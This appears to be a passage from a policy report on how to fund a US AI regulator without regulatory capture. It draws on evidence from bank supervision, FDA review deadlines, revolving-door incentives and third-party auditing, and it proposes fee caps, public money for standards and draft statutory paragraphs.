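Banks that pay high fees are usually large, so researchers have to separate the effect of the fee from the effect of size. *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) does this using the fee schedules. The rate on each extra dollar of assets changes at fixed thresholds, but banks just above and just below a threshold are otherwise much alike. The paper finds that supervisors were more lenient with banks that paid more, letting them borrow more and hold riskier assets. This is the most direct evidence that fees lead to leniency, but the study was still a working paper three years later, and it concerns firms that could change regulators.

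A larger study, *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013), compared state and federal examiners of the same banks. Under a 1994 law, many state-chartered banks alternate between the two every 12 or 18 months. The law fixes the schedule in advance, so federal examiners don't arrive more often when a bank is in trouble. The study found that federal examiners lowered a bank's safety rating almost twice as often as state examiners did. State examiners then reversed part of the effect by raising ratings more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement.

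Banks reported more bad loans and held more capital under federal examiners than under state examiners. States with more lenient supervisors had more bank failures, and more of their banks couldn't repay the government aid they received in the crisis.

Blair and Kushmeider (2006) explain in *Challenges to the Dual Banking System* that state-chartered banks pay their state for supervision, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve examine them free of charge. The more lenient state supervisors were therefore also the ones that banks paid, but Agarwal and colleagues traced the leniency mainly to other causes. State supervisors worried about the local economy, with unemployment having the largest effect, and they were short of money and trained staff. The researchers found no support for the idea that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them. In a 2012 draft, they had named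 capture by local industry as a partial cause.

State supervisors disputed the results. Their association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, sent comments to the economists (CSBS 2012), and critics complained that two of the four authors worked for the Federal Reserve, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. The rotation design addresses much of that complaint, since the authors could not choose which examiner saw which bank.

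When OTS closed in 2011, most of its thrifts moved to the OCC. *The Death of a Regulator* found that their supervision became stricter, but that they also lent about 10% more to small businesses. The thrifts paid assessments under both regulators, so the fees can't explain the stricter supervision.

### Drug approvals just before a deadline

The faster drug reviews that followed the 1992 fee law help patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that earlier access under the fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They estimated that drugs companies later withdrew caused a loss of at most 56,000 years.

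*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drug approvals bunched up in the weeks before deadlines the FDA had promised to meet. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a black-box warning, the FDA's strongest.

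Few drugs are withdrawn, so the margins of error were very wide. FDA staff replied that the dataset contained mistakes and that the corrected data did not support the safety finding. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and stood by their main conclusion. A drafter should treat the bunching as well established, the safety effect as plausible, and the original odds as unreliable.

The rush may have little to do with who pays. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals in several countries also surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved at those times had more reports of serious side effects. Companies don't negotiate these dates with regulators, so any date that officials want to meet can seemingly lead to hurried decisions.

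That finding applies directly to AI. A tester who finds something odd on day 28 of the 30-day review that Demis Hassabis proposes would face the same pressure as a drug reviewer, even if taxpayers paid the tester's salary. The law should let the office extend a review without losing money, as long as it gives written reasons.

### Regulators that don't need the fees

Even without industry fees, a regulator could still be captured in other ways, such as through its staff's prospects of better-paid jobs. *A Regulator's Career Option* (2026) cites an estimate by Kalmenovitz and colleagues for federal agencies that have broad powers, little political supervision and frequent contact with high-paying industries. In those agencies, 49% of regulators responded to the incentive of outside jobs, and they gave up 7.4% of their potential wages to keep those options open. Regulators who later moved to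 industry started fewer enforcement actions and wrote rules that cost companies less. Staff at an AI office would have unusually lucrative outside options.

Companies can also influence a regulator by lobbying, however the regulator is funded. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* found that regulators were 44.7% less likely to start enforcement actions against American banks that lobbied, and that those banks were riskier than the rest.

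Elected officials can weaken a regulator too. In the early twentieth century, some states put previously independent bank regulators under the governor's control. *Independent Regulators and Financial Stability* found that afterwards fewer of the banks they supervised failed during governors' election campaigns. Nationally chartered banks showed no such pattern. Officials were presumably delaying closures until after the election.

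The simplest way for politicians to weaken a regulator is to give it too little money, as Congress did when it cut the CFPB's funding cap. An underfunded office can be lenient without being corrupt because, like the short-staffed state bank supervisors, it may miss problems or lack the people to follow up on them.

### What is different about AI

The best banking evidence comes from firms that could choose their regulator, as Countrywide did when it switched to the friendlier OTS. Developers couldn't do this if Congress created a single federal AI office, so the OTS example is much weaker evidence for AI, unless Congress later set up a second body with overlapping powers and let developers choose between them.

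Developers would, however, be able to choose among the private auditors and verifiers that the FRONTIER Act would make them hire. They would presumably pick their own auditors under President Trump's voluntary accord too. Before 2008, a bank that created a mortgage security paid a credit-rating agency to grade it, and could take its business to a rival. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee described how rating agencies hurried to rate new mortgage securities and collect the fees, then downgraded them in large numbers. That comparison fits private verifiers much better than a public office that every developer has to pay.

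An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a remedy. Factories there used to hire their own pollution auditors, who routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the two-year experiment, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. The reports became much more accurate, and the factories cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the pooled payment contributed. An AI office could copy the whole package by choosing each developer's verifier, paying it from the assessments and rechecking some of its work. The office would then take some of the blame for a poor verifier, and it would need a larger budget.

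Two other differences make an AI regulator harder to protect than a banking regulator. First, Developer A's 38% share of the budget is much larger than the 12% to 15% of the OTS budget that came from Washington Mutual. Second, the regulator would depend on the industry for more than money. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy's *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) points out that outside testers now see models only at the company's discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement, one release at a time. People who can test such models well increasingly work for the private sector. The AI Now Institute adds that evaluators will probably need cloud computing from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which also sell AI products that need oversight.

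An office with guaranteed funding but no right to inspect models would still depend on the companies for access. A legal duty on companies to provide that access matters at least as much as the fee clause. Buying its own computers for the most sensitive tests would be expensive for the office, but it would prevent developers from watching those tests, as they could if the tests ran on their servers.

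### Whose money should pay for standards

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would divide the work into three parts: defining what counts as safe, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. They don't want AI companies to fund the first part. Companies could pay for the tools, perhaps through MLCommons, an industry engineering consortium, and every evaluator could use them.

They compare industry-funded evaluation with the credit-rating agencies, and they doubt that a board with a public majority solves the problem. FINRA has such a board, but its public members can develop their own conflicts of interest over time. They also expect governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to hesitate before accepting standards from an industry-funded American body. Kevin Frazier is more hopeful on that point in his paper.

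The proposal to keep industry money out of standard-setting is sound, because a standard binds every developer and mostly protects people other than developers. But standards are hard to separate from testing tools. Whoever builds a test for deception has to decide what counts as deception, and that decision is part of the standard. A law that lets companies pay for tools should give the office the final choice of which tools to accept.

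Graham Steele of the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, warns about self-regulation by private bodies with public duties. His objection largely does not apply to a government office that collects a compulsory assessment.

Charging developers spares taxpayers a cost that the developers create. In July 2026 an article on Lawfare, a national security law site, argued for a body with compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can veto its decisions. The article pointed out that Congress has used this form where technology moves faster than federal agencies can, as with the electricity grid and futures trading. A Lawfare article from June called AI risk a collective-action problem, in which companies need a common regulator to hold them all to the same rules.

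Industry funding is also common in finance. *Who pays for banking supervision?* surveyed 90 bank supervisors and found that central banks mostly use public money, while separate supervisory authorities are more likely to charge the banks. The reasonable course for AI is to charge developers for inspection and testing, and to design the charge so that no developer gains influence by paying it.

### Safeguards and their costs

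| Danger | Safeguard | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A payer leaves or withholds money | A compulsory charge, due before the year starts | The office bills from forecasts and corrects them a year later |
| One or two firms supply most of the money | A cap on any one payer's share | Smaller developers or taxpayers cover the rest |
| Firms bargain over how the office works | Congress sets any deadlines, and the Director can't negotiate them | Developers have less reason to support the office's budget |
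| Industry money shapes the standards | Separate public money for standards | Taxpayers pay, and Congress can cut the amount |
| Congress replaces public money with fees | A minimum public contribution | The minimum needs a penalty to work, and the penalty can hurt the office |
| The office quietly goes easy on a firm | Published accounts | Staff time, and some risk to sensitive information |

The cap is the hardest of these to set. Congress would need a cap of about 15% of the office's budget, or $18 million, to bring Developer A down to Washington Mutual's share. Even if all six developers paid that much, the office would be $12 million short, and Developer F would owe 1.8% of its revenue.

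A 25% cap is workable, but someone else has to pay the excess. If the office charged it to the other developers, A, B and C would each pay $30 million, and D's bill would rise from $7.7 million to $18.8 million. F would pay nearly four times as large a share of its revenue as A. If taxpayers covered the excess instead, they would pay about $25 million a year.

Paying for standards with public money would provide much of the reduction needed to keep A's share of the budget at 25%. Suppose writing standards took $30 million of the $120 million budget. The developers would share the other $90 million, and A would owe $34.6 million. Taxpayers would then need to add another $4.6 million to bring A's share down to 25% of the full budget.

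Paying for standards from the general fund exposes the office's most contested work to the yearly budget fight unless Congress makes a standing appropriation.

A fee clause cannot stop the regulator's employees from hoping for jobs with Developer A. Congress could ban former staff from working for a developer for a year after they leave, though the AI Now Institute warns that closing the revolving door can make it hard to hire good people in fast-moving fields. Higher pay, which the assessments could fund, would reduce the temptation.

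Congress could add these paragraphs to the model clause:

> (f) Each developer shall pay its assessment for a fiscal year before that year begins.
>
> (g) No developer's assessment may exceed 25 percent of the office's budget for the year. Congress appropriates from the general fund any amount that this limit leaves uncollected.
>
> (h) The Director may pay for writing and revising safety standards only from the general fund. Congress appropriates $30 million a year for that purpose, adjusted for changes in federal pay.
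>
> (i) The Director may not negotiate review times, staffing or performance goals with developers.
>
> (j) Each year the Director shall publish what each developer paid, the staff hours spent on each developer, and the number and age of the safety findings that each developer has not yet fixed.

Paragraph (a) of the clause would then have to exclude the cost of standards from the developers' total. Paragraph (h) also serves as the minimum public contribution. It avoids the FDA's refund rule, but a later Congress could still repeal the paragraph. Under paragraph (i), developers could comment on proposed rules like anyone else.

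Paragraph (j) is a response to Washington Mutual. OTS knew about hundreds of deficiencies at the bank, but bank ratings are normally confidential, so outsiders couldn't see how long the agency had waited. Secrecy makes sense for banks because bad news can start a run on deposits, but AI developers have no depositors. Details of an unfixed flaw could still help an attacker, so the paragraph requires only the number and age of findings.
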